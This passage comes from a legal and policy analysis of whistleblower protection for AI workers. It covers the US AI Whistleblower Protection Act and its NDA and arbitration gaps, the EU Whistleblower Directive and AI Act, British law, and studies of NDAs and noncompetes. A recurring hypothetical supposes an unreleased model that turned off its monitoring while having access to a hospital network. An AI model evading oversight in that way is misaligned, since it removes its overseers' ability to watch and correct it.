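Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want Congress to delete the words about the company's response. They note that no comparable law makes a worker show both a danger and an inadequate response, and that a company could cite even a cosmetic response in its defence. The reasonable-belief standard makes this less serious than they suggest, since a worker who reasonably but wrongly believed the response was inadequate could still be protected. The wording is a bigger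 problem for a worker who goes to an agency on the day she discovers a danger, because it is hard to say that her employer has failed to respond when it hasn't had time to do so.

The bill protects reports to the Attorney General, any "regulatory or law enforcement agency", and any member or committee of Congress. It also protects reports to a supervisor, or to a colleague whom the worker reasonably believes can deal with the problem. The text does not limit "agency" to federal agencies, so a letter to California's Attorney General probably counts, although Gitau and colleagues want Congress to list state officials expressly. The bill does not protect reports to journalists or private evaluators, so it would not have covered what Tomek Korbak told the evaluator METR before OpenAI dismissed him.

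### From the Labor Department to a jury

A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department, which would apply the procedure it already uses for airline whistleblowers. The burden of proof would be the same as under section 4712 and California's laws.

If the department made no final decision within 180 days of a worker's complaint, she could sue in federal court, where either side could ask for a jury. If the department ruled against her within that time, she could ask an appeals court to review the decision but would not get a jury trial.

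A worker who waits more than 90 days to complain to the Labor Department could lose a claim that she thinks she has years to bring. For lawsuits, the bill refers to six years from the retaliation, three years from when the worker learned the key facts, and an outer limit of ten years. Gitau and colleagues read this as giving her the later of the first two dates, which is sensible because the ten-year limit would otherwise have no purpose. But she can't sue unless she has first complained to the Department, and the bill sets no deadline of its own for that complaint. It adopts the rules of the airline law, which allow only 90 days.

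A worker who won would get her job back with her seniority intact, twice her lost pay with interest, compensation for other harm, and her legal fees. The bill would combine Dodd-Frank's double back pay with the right to a jury that Sarbanes-Oxley protects. Unlike the SEC's whistleblower programme, the bill would not pay awards for information.

### Whether the bill would void an NDA

The section on retaliation ends with an anti-waiver rule, under which the "rights and remedies provided for in this section" cannot be "waived or altered by any contract, agreement, policy form, or condition of employment". The rule preserves the right not to suffer retaliation and the remedies for it, but it doesn't make an NDA void. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, tells its clients that the bill would override NDAs, which is roughly right for some disputes.

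If the evaluator wrote to a senator and the company fired her for breaching her NDA, the company could not use the NDA as a defence. Otherwise, a company could remove the protection by having its workers sign one.

If the company sued her for breach instead, she would probably win, but the bill's text is less clear. The bill forbids employers to threaten, harass or "in any other manner discriminate against" a worker in the terms of her employment or "post-employment". A lawsuit over a protected report arguably fits those words. She could also raise the public-policy defence, which would be far stronger than it is today because she could cite a federal statute that protects workers who report AI dangers to the government.

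A company would not violate the bill by having its staff sign an NDA that forbids all reports to government, as long as it never tried to enforce the NDA. The bill contains no ban like the ones in Rule 21F-17 and SB 53. This omission is surprising because Senator Grassley's office cited his letter about OpenAI's restrictive NDAs as background when it announced the bill.

Gitau and colleagues propose filling this gap with a rule modelled on the SEC's. The rule would prohibit "imposing, maintaining, enforcing, or threatening to enforce" an agreement that workers could reasonably understand as restricting protected reports. Without such a rule, the bill would mostly help people who already know their rights and are willing to test them. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* warns that companies can use broad NDAs to undermine a whistleblower law unless the law makes those agreements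 unenforceable.

### The bar on arbitration

The anti-waiver rule expressly covers any agreement that requires arbitration, mediation or a similar process "prior to seeking relief". Because the rule mentions arbitration, it should pass the test in *Epic Systems*, while the more general wording of the federal contracting statutes may not.

The bill's wording is still clumsier than that of Sarbanes-Oxley. A company could argue that the bill's phrase "prior to" bars only arbitration required before a lawsuit, not arbitration that replaces one. That argument should fail, because an agreement to arbitrate instead of suing would waive the court remedy altogether. Congress could avoid the dispute by copying the Sarbanes-Oxley sentence on arbitration.

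The ban on forced arbitration would apply only to claims under the new law. If the evaluator also sued under SB 53, a judge could send that claim to an arbitrator and keep the federal claim in court, much as courts already divide Sarbanes-Oxley cases.

### The employers' objections

Employers object first that the bill is vague. Fisher Phillips warns of complaints about allegedly biased algorithms, inadequate safeguards and "other subjective concerns". Supporters answer that the phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law protecting federal employees, and that courts have applied it for decades. Under the test in *Chambers*, a worker who merely distrusts an algorithm would lose. This is a good defense of that phrase, but "appropriately respond" has no such history. Employers have as much reason as workers to want those words removed or defined.

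The second objection is the cost to employers. Fisher Phillips expects companies to preserve messages about AI concerns, revise their NDA templates and retrain managers. LawAI considers whistleblower laws a light burden on industry, and large companies already do most of this work for other employment laws. The burden would be more noticeable for a small business that uses AI only to book appointments. Fisher Phillips suggests that industry groups may want to comment on whether the bill should cover every employer that uses AI tools or only developers. Limiting the bill to developers would reduce the cost, but it would also exclude workers such as a radiographer who notices that her hospital's diagnostic model is missing tumours.

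The most serious worry is leaks. LawAI explains that if a law protected every disclosure about the most advanced models, a company could obtain a rival's secrets by hiring one of its employees. A published account of a dangerous capability could also help someone reproduce it. The bill largely avoids both problems by protecting only reports made to the government or within the company. It could also make secrets safer by protecting engineers who report that their employer's models are easy to steal. In a statement released by the Office of Senator Coons (2025), Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called transparency about AI "a public interest and national security imperative".

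Some risk of leaks would remain, because a worker could send sensitive details to any of the 535 members of Congress, whose offices vary in how well they handle secrets. LawAI recommends that federal legislation create a hotline or a designated office to receive reports securely, but the bill creates neither.

The bill also leaves workers exposed to trade-secret claims, because it protects only a "lawful act" of providing information and doesn't amend trade-secret law. The evaluator might attach confidential logs to a report of a danger that breaks no law. The federal trade-secret immunity doesn't cover such a report, so the company could argue that her disclosure was unlawful and that she had therefore lost the bill's protection. Congress could solve this by extending the immunity to confidential reports of substantial and specific dangers.

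Grassley made a simpler case for the bill in a June 2025 interview quoted in Whistleblower Network News' *Senator*. He said that AI workers had come to him because they wanted to expose problems, and that they needed the same protection as whistleblowers in government or other industries. This is a good reason to pass some law, but it doesn't answer the objections to the bill's wording.

### What supporters would add

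Gitau and colleagues call for changes that would make the bill considerably stronger. Several concern people or reports that it leaves out.

The bill would only partly protect the staff of outside evaluators. Suppose a METR researcher finds that a developer has reported only its favourable test results. METR, not the developer, pays her, so the developer is not her "employer" under the bill. METR could not punish her for telling an agency, but the developer could cut off her access or press METR to take her off the project. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone to whom a company gives access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. This change would matter more as governments and developers rely more on outside testing.

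Another gap is that the bill protects reports of federal violations but not state ones, even though most of the specific duties on AI developers come from states such as California. California's whistleblower laws cover only employees, so a freelancer who reported that a company had missed SB 53's deadline for disclosing an incident would have no claim under them. The freelancer would have a claim under the federal bill only if the incident also involved a substantial and specific danger.

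The bill doubles "back pay" without specifying whether that includes equity. According to self-reported figures that Gitau and colleagues cite, the median engineer at Anthropic earns about $557,000 a year, of which 44% to 57% is equity. If half of that pay is equity, double back pay for one year would be about $557,000 without the equity and $1.1 million with it. An engineer might recover the equity as ordinary damages, but courts disagree about how to treat unvested shares, and some consider their value too speculative.

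Many AI researchers are also in the United States on employer-sponsored visas, so they can lose the right to stay if they are fired. Gitau and colleagues propose treating the withdrawal of sponsorship in response to a report as retaliation. The worker could stay and work for up to two years, with renewals while her case continues. They also propose presuming that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation unless the company proves otherwise. They take this rule from a California law.

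Their proposed fines are more ambitious. A company that retaliated could be fined up to 1% of its worldwide annual revenue for each violation, or $100 million if its revenue were $10 billion. Boards would take fines that large seriously, but business groups would also have a much stronger reason to fight a bill that has had support from both parties. Their proposal to protect some public disclosures, such as those made when official channels have failed or the danger is imminent, could meet similar resistance. They acknowledge that this protection has no precedent in American law.

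### The defence bill amendment

The Senate bill was still in the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. By then, its sponsors had tried a faster route through the defence authorisation bill, which Congress passes every year and to which legislators often try to attach other proposals. Grassley and Coons submitted amendment 6115 to that bill on 24 June (Congressional Record, 2026). The Senate ordered the amendment "to lie on the table", which means that senators had neither adopted nor rejected it and could call it up later.

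Sayidali and colleagues describe the amendment's protections as nearly identical to the original bill's. They say the amendment extends protection to contractors, but the original bill already covers independent contractors. They also say the amendment protects reports of substantial and specific dangers and bars forced arbitration.

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated defence bill on 8 December. The negotiators worked from the version the committee approved on 16 June and the version the House passed on 22 July. Grassley and Coons submitted their amendment eight days after the committee's approval, so it could be in the negotiated bill only if the House had passed similar language or the negotiators had added it.

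The committee's announcement doesn't mention AI whistleblowers, and neither do the titles of the nine divisions in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). A provision of a few pages could still be inside one of them, such as "Other Matters", so it is unconfirmed whether the bill includes it. Even if it does, the provision won't protect anyone until the defence bill becomes law.

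### The House draft and state laws

In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of a much larger proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which had no bill number. Section 113 has the same heading as the retaliation section of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Obernolte had also sponsored. Sayidali and colleagues report that the draft too would bar forced arbitration and protect both internal and external reports. But they consider Grassley's bill the strongest proposal, and say its defining feature is that it protects people who report dangers that break no law.

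The draft's general definitions are much closer to SB 53 and set the same thresholds for catastrophic risk. They limit "frontier developer" to companies with more than $50 million in revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model above California's computing threshold. They do not define which workers count as whistleblowers, so whether a contractor is covered depends on the wording of section 113. The definition of a critical safety incident is broader than California's because it includes any failure of a model's "risk-mitigation measures", whether or not the model deceived anyone.

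The draft's federal rules would also displace state ones for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The relevant section concerns state laws "regulating artificial intelligence model development", a description that fits SB 53's rules on safety frameworks and incident reports.

It is less clear whether the draft's preemption would cover SB 53's whistleblower rules. California could argue that the rules govern employment, not model development, while a developer would answer that they belong to the same act and apply only to companies that train the largest models. If the developer won, its safety staff could lose California's ban on contracts that prevent reports. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would not replace that ban, so a package combining its terms with the draft's preemption could give those workers better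 remedies for retaliation but weaker protection from restrictive NDAs.

Whistleblower laws that apply to every industry, such as California Labor Code 1102.5 and New York Labor Law 740, would be much harder to describe as regulating AI development. A Californian who could no longer report a breach of SB 53 could still use section 1102.5 to report a breach of the federal duties that replaced it. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has no preemption clause, so if Congress passed it on its own, workers could use it alongside their state's law.

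Preemption looked less likely by December. The draft's audit and transparency rules became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Trahan has since revised that bill, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that her new version and two other recent proposals, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act, would all leave stronger state laws in place.

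The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then expire, so Grassley and his colleagues will have to reintroduce their proposal unless the defence bill contains the amendment.

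## European Union and British law

EU and British law already override contract terms that would stop an AI worker from making a protected report, and both let her take a retaliation claim to a court or tribunal even if she signed an arbitration clause. EU law protects reports about breaches of certain EU laws, which since August 2026 have included the AI Act. British law protects reports of dangers even when no law is broken, but Britain has no AI regulator to receive them.

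### Who the EU Directive covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, sets minimum standards that each member state had to write into its own law by December 2021. A worker relies mainly on her country's law, which may give her more protection than the Directive requires.

The Directive covers employees, self-employed people, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees, and anyone who works under the direction of a contractor, subcontractor or supplier. It also covers people who have left the job, and applicants who learned of a breach while being interviewed. It would therefore protect a freelance red-teamer, whom California's laws leave out, and a data labeller at an outside firm.

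The Directive also protects colleagues and relatives of the person who reports, and organisations she owns or works for, from retaliation. This fills a gap that supporters of the American bill have complained about. If a METR researcher reported a developer and the developer cancelled METR's contract in response, METR could have a claim, because the Directive counts cancelling a contract for services early as retaliation.

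The worker needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and that it concerns a breach within the Directive's scope. A reasonable suspicion is enough, and the breach can be one that hasn't happened yet but very likely will. She can report through her company's internal channel, to the authority her country has designated, or to an EU body such as the AI Office. She doesn't have to try the company first.

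METR is not one of these recipients, but the public sometimes is. A worker may go public if the authorities took no appropriate action within three months (six in some cases), or if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. She could therefore in principle be protected for telling the public something she could not safely have told METR in private.

### Breaking an NDA in order to report

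Under Article 21, a worker who makes a protected report has not breached "any restriction on disclosure of information" and is not liable for making it. The Directive's preamble lists nondisclosure agreements and loyalty clauses among the obligations a company cannot use against her.

Article 21 of the EU Whistleblower Directive covers claims for breach of an NDA, disclosure of trade secrets, defamation and copyright infringement, and lets a worker ask a court to dismiss such a case because of her report. An American worker needs the public-policy defence for her NDA and a separate federal immunity for trade secrets, and she may still have to defend a claim for defamation or copyright infringement.

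It applies only if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. This condition has much the same effect as the American rulings on workers who copied too much, so she would again be safer sending a few pages of logs than a whole month's.

Under Article 21, a worker is not liable for how she obtained the documents unless obtaining them was a crime in its own right. A worker who opened a file that company policy told her to leave alone should therefore not be liable, but one who broke into a colleague's account would be liable under her country's criminal law, even if the report itself was protected.

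The EU Whistleblower Directive does not override national rules on classified information or legal professional privilege, so it would not allow an engineer to send classified defence files to EU authorities.

If a company punishes a worker after she reports a concern, she has to prove only that she made the report and suffered harm. The court then presumes retaliation, and the company has to prove that it had a justified reason. Member states must also penalise anyone who hinders or tries to hinder a report, or who brings a vexatious lawsuit over one. An NDA with no exception for reports to regulators could count as an attempt to hinder, much as it would under the SEC's Rule 21F-17. The size of the penalty depends on the country.

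### Why an arbitration clause does not bind her

Under Article 24, no agreement, policy or condition of employment, "including a pre-dispute arbitration agreement", may waive or limit the Directive's rights and remedies. Congress dropped similar wording from the statute on federal contractors.

The European text gives companies less room to argue. An employer could still argue that an arbitration clause does not waive or limit any rights if the arbitrator can award every remedy. That argument should fail, because it would make the text's reference to arbitration almost pointless. The EU's Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on the question. It will rarely arise in countries such as Germany and France, where employees can generally take individual disputes to a labour court even if their contracts require arbitration.

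The word "pre-dispute" matters here. Article 24 doesn't stop a worker who already has a claim from deciding that she would prefer an arbitrator.

### How the AI Act uses the Directive

Article 87 of the AI Act applies the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act and to the people who make them. It took effect on 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* pointed out that people who reported breaches of the Act before then risked retaliation. AIWI noted that some of them might have had protection because the Directive already covered areas such as product safety and personal data. An engineer who reported in March 2026 that a chatbot was leaking its users' details could have relied on that older coverage, but a colleague who reported only that the company had skipped a risk assessment required by the AI Act probably could not.

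The EU amended the Act shortly before Article 87, the whistleblower rule, took effect. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the amending regulation appeared on 24 July and came into force three days later. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) leaves Article 87 unchanged, as its amendments skip from Article 77 to Article 95. It rewrites parts of Article 113, which sets the starting dates, but the delays it introduces do not apply to Article 87.

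The Digital Omnibus reduces what a worker can report by postponing the main duties on "high-risk" AI systems, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, lists software for ranking emergency calls as high-risk. A worker who finds in late 2026 that such software has had almost no testing may have no breach to report for another year, unless the company is breaking another law.

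The AI Act duties that matter most to staff at the leading laboratories are those on general-purpose models, which are already in force. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) explains that companies with the most advanced models must address risks including loss of human control.

An annex to the Directive lists the EU laws it covers, and the AI Act did not amend that list to include itself. Some countries copied the list into their own statutes, so a company could argue that the national law doesn't cover AI Act reports. The worker would answer that the AI Act is a regulation, which applies in every member state without any national law, and that judges must read national statutes consistently with it as far as they can. She should win that argument, but it would be better to know before reporting whether her country has updated its list.

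### The AI Office's reporting channel

The AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Under the Omnibus, it is now also solely responsible, with some exceptions, for AI systems that a company builds on its own model, which would include most of the best-known chatbots.

The European Commission opened a channel for AI Act whistleblowers in November 2025. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, explains that employees, contractors, shareholders and board members can all use it. According to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page, a worker can write in any official EU language, attach documents and withhold her name. She receives a secure inbox where she can follow the progress of her report and answer officials' questions while staying anonymous.

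She needs to pick the right form, because the Office has three. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* compares them:

| Route | Who can use it | What it covers | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to the company | General-purpose models, and AI systems the Office supervises | Yes |
| General complaints tool | Any person or organisation | AI systems the Office supervises, but not the duties on general-purpose models | No |
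| Downstream complaints | Companies that build products on someone else's model | The duties on general-purpose models | No |

A worker who mistakenly used the general complaints tool would have to identify herself, and the tool doesn't cover complaints about general-purpose models.

If the company later works out who sent an anonymous report, the Directive still protects her, provided that she met the usual conditions.

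The Office has the powers to follow up on even a short tip. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that powers over general-purpose models took effect in August, allowing the Office to demand documents, evaluate a model, order the company to fix a problem, and fine it. The article also reports a complaint from Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, that the EU learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post. The EU might have learned of it sooner from an employee's report.

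### If no EU law has been broken

The main weakness of the European rules is that they protect only reports about breaches of laws the Directive covers. The Directive defines "breach" to include conduct that is technically lawful but defeats the purpose of a rule. A developer that kept relabelling a widely used internal model as an "experiment" to avoid the Act's duties might be committing a breach in this sense. But the Directive does not protect a researcher who reports her fear that next year's models will be uncontrollable if she can't point to any rule that her company is breaking or evading.

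The evaluator's case would be arguable if she worked in Dublin. The model that disabled its monitoring was unreleased, and the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. The company would say that this exemption covers everything she saw. She could reply that the company was using the model for ordinary work rather than testing it, and that the Act requires companies with the most advanced models to assess risks from a model's development as well as its sale.

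No court has decided who is right, but she needs only reasonable grounds to believe that her report falls within the Directive's scope. Because the legal question is unsettled, she could be wrong and still meet that standard. This would be harder if the Commission published clear guidance that purely internal models are exempt.

The Directive lets countries protect other kinds of report, so national law may cover what the Directive does not. Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act, for example, covers reports of danger to any individual's health or safety, whether or not anyone has broken a law. This is useful because several American AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have offices in Dublin.

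### An employee in California whose company sells in Europe

Gao notes that the AI Act applies to companies outside the EU that supply the European market. The AI Office can therefore investigate the employer of the evaluator in California. The Commission's description of the whistleblower tool doesn't require users to live in Europe, so she can send a report now.

The Directive might not protect her after she reports. It requires member states to protect people who report and doesn't expressly exclude those who work outside the EU. But if her employer fired her in San Francisco, an American judge or arbitrator would hear the case and apply American law. Article 21 might help if the company sued her in a European court, but the company would have no reason to sue there.

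American law also protects workers less when they report to EU officials than when they report to California officials. Neither the federal trade-secret immunity nor SB 53 covers reports to foreign officials, and California's general whistleblower law would not cover a report that alleges only a breach of the EU's AI Act.

She would have to rely on the public-policy defence if the company sued over her NDA. The Army's report in *Fomby-Denson* went to the German police, so a foreign recipient does not rule out the defence. But that case concerned a suspected crime, whereas breaches of the AI Act mostly lead to fines on companies.

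AIWI suggests that American insiders may qualify for SEC protection and should get legal advice first. To qualify, they would have to report a possible securities violation separately to the SEC. The same approach works with California's rules, since one incident can breach both the AI Act and SB 53. The evaluator could report to the Attorney General first, wait until that report is on file, and then describe the incident to the AI Office anonymously without attaching anything. If the company retaliated, she could point to her protected report to the Attorney General, although she would still have to show that the company fired her because of that report.

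The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models gives a worker a little more protection. It treats not retaliating against workers who inform the authorities about systemic risks as one sign of a healthy safety culture, and it isn't limited to workers in Europe. If a company that had signed the code retaliated against her, she could embarrass it publicly, but she couldn't sue it for breaking the code.

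Her position would change if she moved to the company's Dublin office. EU rules generally let employees keep the mandatory protections of the country where they usually work, even if their contract says California law applies.

### What a worker in Britain may report

Britain left the EU before the Directive's deadline and never adopted it. British protections for whistleblowers, which Parliament added in 1998, are in the Employment Rights Act 1996.

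Section 43B lists the kinds of wrongdoing and danger that a worker may report. One is that the health or safety of any individual "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered". The danger need not involve a breach of the law, and it need only affect one person, far fewer than SB 53 requires. The worker must reasonably believe that her information tends to show the danger and that disclosing it is in the public interest.

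Section 43B also covers failures to comply with a legal obligation, anywhere in the world and under any country's law. A researcher in London who learns that her employer's American parent company missed a reporting deadline under SB 53 can report it.

The word "likely" in the statute may cause trouble for workers with long-range concerns. In *Kraus v Penna* (2004), an appeal tribunal read it to mean more probable than not. The case was about a predicted breach of law, but an employer would quote it against a researcher who thinks a future model has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. Her best reply is that the statutory test is whether someone is likely to be *endangered*, not whether someone is likely to be hurt. People living below a badly built dam, for example, are in danger even if it will probably hold.

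In British law, "worker" is a broader category than "employee". It includes most agency staff and many contractors, but not someone who is really running her own business. A red-teamer with five clients may therefore fall outside the British rules, although EU rules would cover her.

### Who in Britain could receive the report

Reports to the employer, under section 43C, are the easiest to protect. To report outside the company, a worker would normally use section 43F, which protects reports to "prescribed persons", the bodies on a government list. She must reasonably believe that the matter falls within that body's remit and that her report is substantially true.

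The list doesn't appear to include any body responsible for the safety of AI models in general. Several bodies cover part of the subject:

- the Information Commissioner, for misuse of personal data
- Ofcom, for online safety
- the Health and Safety Executive and local councils, for work activities that endanger the public
- members of Parliament, for any matter that another body on the list covers

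Councils usually enforce health and safety law in offices. From a careful reading of the list of prescribed persons, a researcher at a laboratory near King's Cross station could therefore conclude that the London Borough of Camden is the proper authority for reports about a model that evades its monitoring, though an MP would probably be a better choice.

The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, would understand the report better than any prescribed person, but it is not one itself. A worker can still go to it under section 43G or 43H, which cover all other recipients, including journalists. Both sections add the conditions that she not act for personal gain and that her decision be reasonable in all the circumstances. Section 43G also requires a further reason, such as having already told her employer. Section 43H drops that requirement if the failure is exceptionally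 serious. Tribunals consider who received the information, so a confidential letter to the Institute should be much easier to justify than a press interview.

### Void terms and the right to a tribunal

Section 43J voids any term that "purports to preclude the worker from making a protected disclosure". It applies to every agreement between a worker and her employer, including one that settles a lawsuit, so a British version of OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements could not have stopped anyone from making a protected disclosure.

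Section 43J also voids Google DeepMind's lifetime clause where it would prevent protected disclosures. Breese (2026), in *'Nice face of the devil'*, credits Sofia Liguori's resignation with Google's U-turn on silencing former staff. But Google never had the power to block her protected disclosures, because that part of the clause was void from the day she signed it. Section 43J does not affect the rest of the clause. If a former researcher criticises Google's military contracts on television and her remarks don't qualify as a protected disclosure, she has to rely on Google's assurance or on some other legal argument.

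Section 203 voids any term, including an arbitration clause, that would stop a person from bringing a claim under the Act to an employment tribunal. The leading case on arbitration clauses is the High Court's *Clyde & Co v Bates van Winkelhof* (2011). Krista Bates van Winkelhof, a partner in the law firm Clyde & Co, worked with an associated firm in Tanzania. In November 2010, she reported that the head of the Tanzanian firm had admitted paying bribes. Clyde & Co expelled her in January 2011, and she brought a whistleblowing claim in a tribunal.

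The partnership agreement required disputes to go to mediation and then arbitration, and the firm asked the High Court to pause the tribunal case until she had completed both. The court refused, because section 203 made the clause void to the extent that it kept her from the tribunal. The firm also argued that a partner was not a "worker". The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 2014, and its ruling should help senior AI researchers whose contracts describe them as partners or consultants.

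An American judge would very probably have sent the same dispute to arbitration, because general rules like section 203 have usually failed the test in *Epic Systems*.

A worker can still give up her claim in a settlement, usually after taking independent legal advice. Even then, section 43J preserves her right to make a protected report. Section 203 does not cover the employer's claims. A company could ask an arbitrator to enforce a non-disparagement clause, as Meta did against Sarah Wynn-Williams, and a worker in London would then have to raise section 43J as her defence.

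### The evaluator in London

If the evaluator had done the same job in London, she would have been protected from the moment she told her manager, as long as she reasonably believed that the model was likely to endanger someone or that the company was breaching a legal duty. Dodd-Frank would not have protected her at that stage. Her message should contain facts, because tribunals distinguish between disclosing information and merely making an allegation. For example, "The model turned off its monitoring at 2:14 and had access to a hospital's network" is much better than "our oversight is a joke".

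If the company fired her mainly because of that message, the dismissal would be automatically unfair. She wouldn't need a minimum period of service, and the law puts no cap on her compensation, which matters to someone with a large equity grant. She could also ask the tribunal to continue her contract and pay until the full hearing, but she would have to apply within seven days of the dismissal. The normal deadline for the claim itself has long been three months, but Parliament voted in 2025 to extend it to six, so she should check which limit applies.

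A contract governed by California law wouldn't deprive her of these rights. Section 204 of the Act makes the governing law irrelevant, and the Act clearly covers someone who lives and works in London.

She has to be more careful about the logs. In *Bolton School v Evans* (2006), a technology teacher thought his school's new computer network was insecure. He broke into it to prove the point, told the head, and received a formal warning. The Court of Appeal held that the school had disciplined him for the break-in, not for what he disclosed, so the whistleblowing rules didn't protect him. A safety researcher who tests a company's controls without permission could easily end up in the same position.

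The Employment Rights Act has no counterpart to the EU's express immunity for trade secrets, but English judges have long recognised a public-interest defence to claims over confidential information. In *Lion Laboratories v Evans* (1985), two former technicians gave a newspaper internal documents that cast doubt on a breath-testing machine used by the police. The Court of Appeal allowed publication, even though the manufacturer had done nothing wrong, because drivers might be facing unjust convictions. The case is helpful to AI workers because it concerned a technical product that might not work as its maker said. But the court weighed the public interest on the facts of that case, and a researcher can't be sure in advance how a court would weigh it in hers.

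### The NDA proposals of November 2026

On 24 November 2026, the British government announced new limits on NDAs, to take effect in January. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister calls time on abusers hiding in plain sight* (2026), victims of crime will be free to speak to anyone, including the media, even if they have signed an NDA. The law will also void any clause in a new NDA with an employer that stops a worker from speaking about harassment they experience or witness at work. The government promised to set out next steps in 2027 for people outside ordinary workplaces, such as freelancers.

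The announcement doesn't mention AI, and the changes would do almost nothing for someone with a safety concern. A researcher could talk publicly about seeing a manager sexually harass a colleague, but she would gain no new right to talk about seeing a model disable its monitoring. Even a researcher whose manager bullied her for raising safety concerns might not benefit, because harassment in British equality law generally has to relate to a characteristic such as sex, race or disability.

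Two public figures quickly asked the government to go further. Moran (2026), in *NDAs must never be used to silence victims*, welcomed the speed of the announcement, which came a week after she raised the issue with the prime minister in Parliament, but argued that the law should protect everyone. Sarah Wynn-Williams made the case for protecting technology workers in the annual Orwell lecture in London. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of a Guardian report, she said insiders need to be able to sound the alarm about AI because Parliament, the press and the courts are all "outside the building". She asked the government to "make it retrospective, ban NDAs, allow people to speak".

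She also said that the courts enforce the contracts technology companies use to buy silence. British courts do enforce them against much public criticism, but no NDA has been able to forbid a protected report since the late 1990s. A ban on all NDAs would go too far, because a laboratory could no longer use a contract to stop an employee from publishing its model weights. Her argument for making the rules retrospective is stronger, because the harassment rule will cover only new agreements and the people who know most about today's models have already signed theirs.

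A smaller change would do more to help someone who wants to warn the government rather than the public. Ministers could add the AI Security Institute to the list of prescribed persons by order, without a new Act. A researcher in London could then report to the Institute, as well as to her MP or the borough council.

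## Whether void terms still keep workers silent

Staff at Google DeepMind in London wanted Google to delete its lifetime non-disparagement clause, even though British law had always made the clause void against a protected disclosure. Their request was reasonable because a void term can still keep a worker quiet if she believes it is valid, or if she suspects it is void but can't afford to find out in court. Economists have studied this effect among ordinary American workers, but there is much less evidence about AI staff.

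### Workers who believe unenforceable terms

The best evidence concerns noncompetes, promises not to join a competitor after leaving a job. They are convenient to study because some states enforce them and others, including California, mostly don't. Prescott and Starr (2024), in *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability*, found that employees tend to believe their noncompetes are enforceable even when they clearly aren't. This belief probably led some to pass up better jobs, and it made them think their employer was more likely to take legal action if they competed.

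Prescott and Starr then ran an experiment in which they told employees whether their noncompetes were enforceable. The information changed what employees believed and what they said they would do, but an unenforceable noncompete still seemed to influence whether they would take a new job. Perhaps they feared being sued, even if they would eventually win, or felt obliged to keep a promise even if the law didn't require it.

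In a national survey of 11,500 people, workers with noncompetes changed jobs less often even in states that don't enforce them, and frequently gave the noncompete as an important reason for turning down a competitor's offer.

Workers may also forget what they signed until the company reminds them. *Clause and Effect*, a field experiment by Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr covering about 14,000 job offers to freelance recruiters, randomly varied whether the contract contained a noncompete. Removing it increased movement between competing employers by 36% to 52%. Yet many workers seemed unaware of the noncompete until the company contacted them after the job ended. A comparable reminder for an AI worker is a letter about her confidentiality obligations, sent the week she resigns.

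### What happened when states narrowed NDAs

Research on NDAs is newer. California, New Jersey and Illinois passed laws, effective in 2019 and 2020, that stopped employers from using NDAs to hide various kinds of unlawful conduct at work. Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022), in *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, used these laws to test whether NDAs had been suppressing employees' criticism on Glassdoor, a website where people rate their employers. They compared how reviews changed after the laws in industries that use many NDAs and in industries that use fewer, then made the same comparison in states without such laws. This helps rule out the possibility that reviews were getting harsher everywhere.

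In the study's final version, described in the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026), average ratings fell by about 6%, mainly at companies that already had low ratings. Mentions of harassment rose 24%. Reviewers wrote about 8% more under "Cons" and no more under "Pros". In the 2022 version, reviewers also became about 20% less likely to conceal details such as their job title, which suggests they were less afraid of retaliation.

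Complaints to two federal agencies, the EEOC and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), also appeared to increase, which is the finding most relevant to safety reports. *Astra* had already held in 1996 that a settlement could not stop employees from helping the EEOC. If the state laws led more people to contact the EEOC, some of them had probably been obeying terms that no court would have enforced.

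Sockin and colleagues attribute 20% to 30% of the laws' effects on ratings and concealment to news coverage of NDAs, which peaked around the time the laws passed. A law that voids a term but gets little public attention should therefore have a smaller effect.

### How far this applies to AI researchers

AI researchers differ from the workers in these studies in ways that make the overall effect hard to predict. They can usually afford to consult a lawyer, and many learned from the dispute over OpenAI's exit paperwork that a company may back down. Those in California also often see colleagues move between rival laboratories, which is good evidence that noncompetes there seldom matter. But they have hardly any similar evidence that workers can report to regulators despite void terms, because a successful report may stay confidential.

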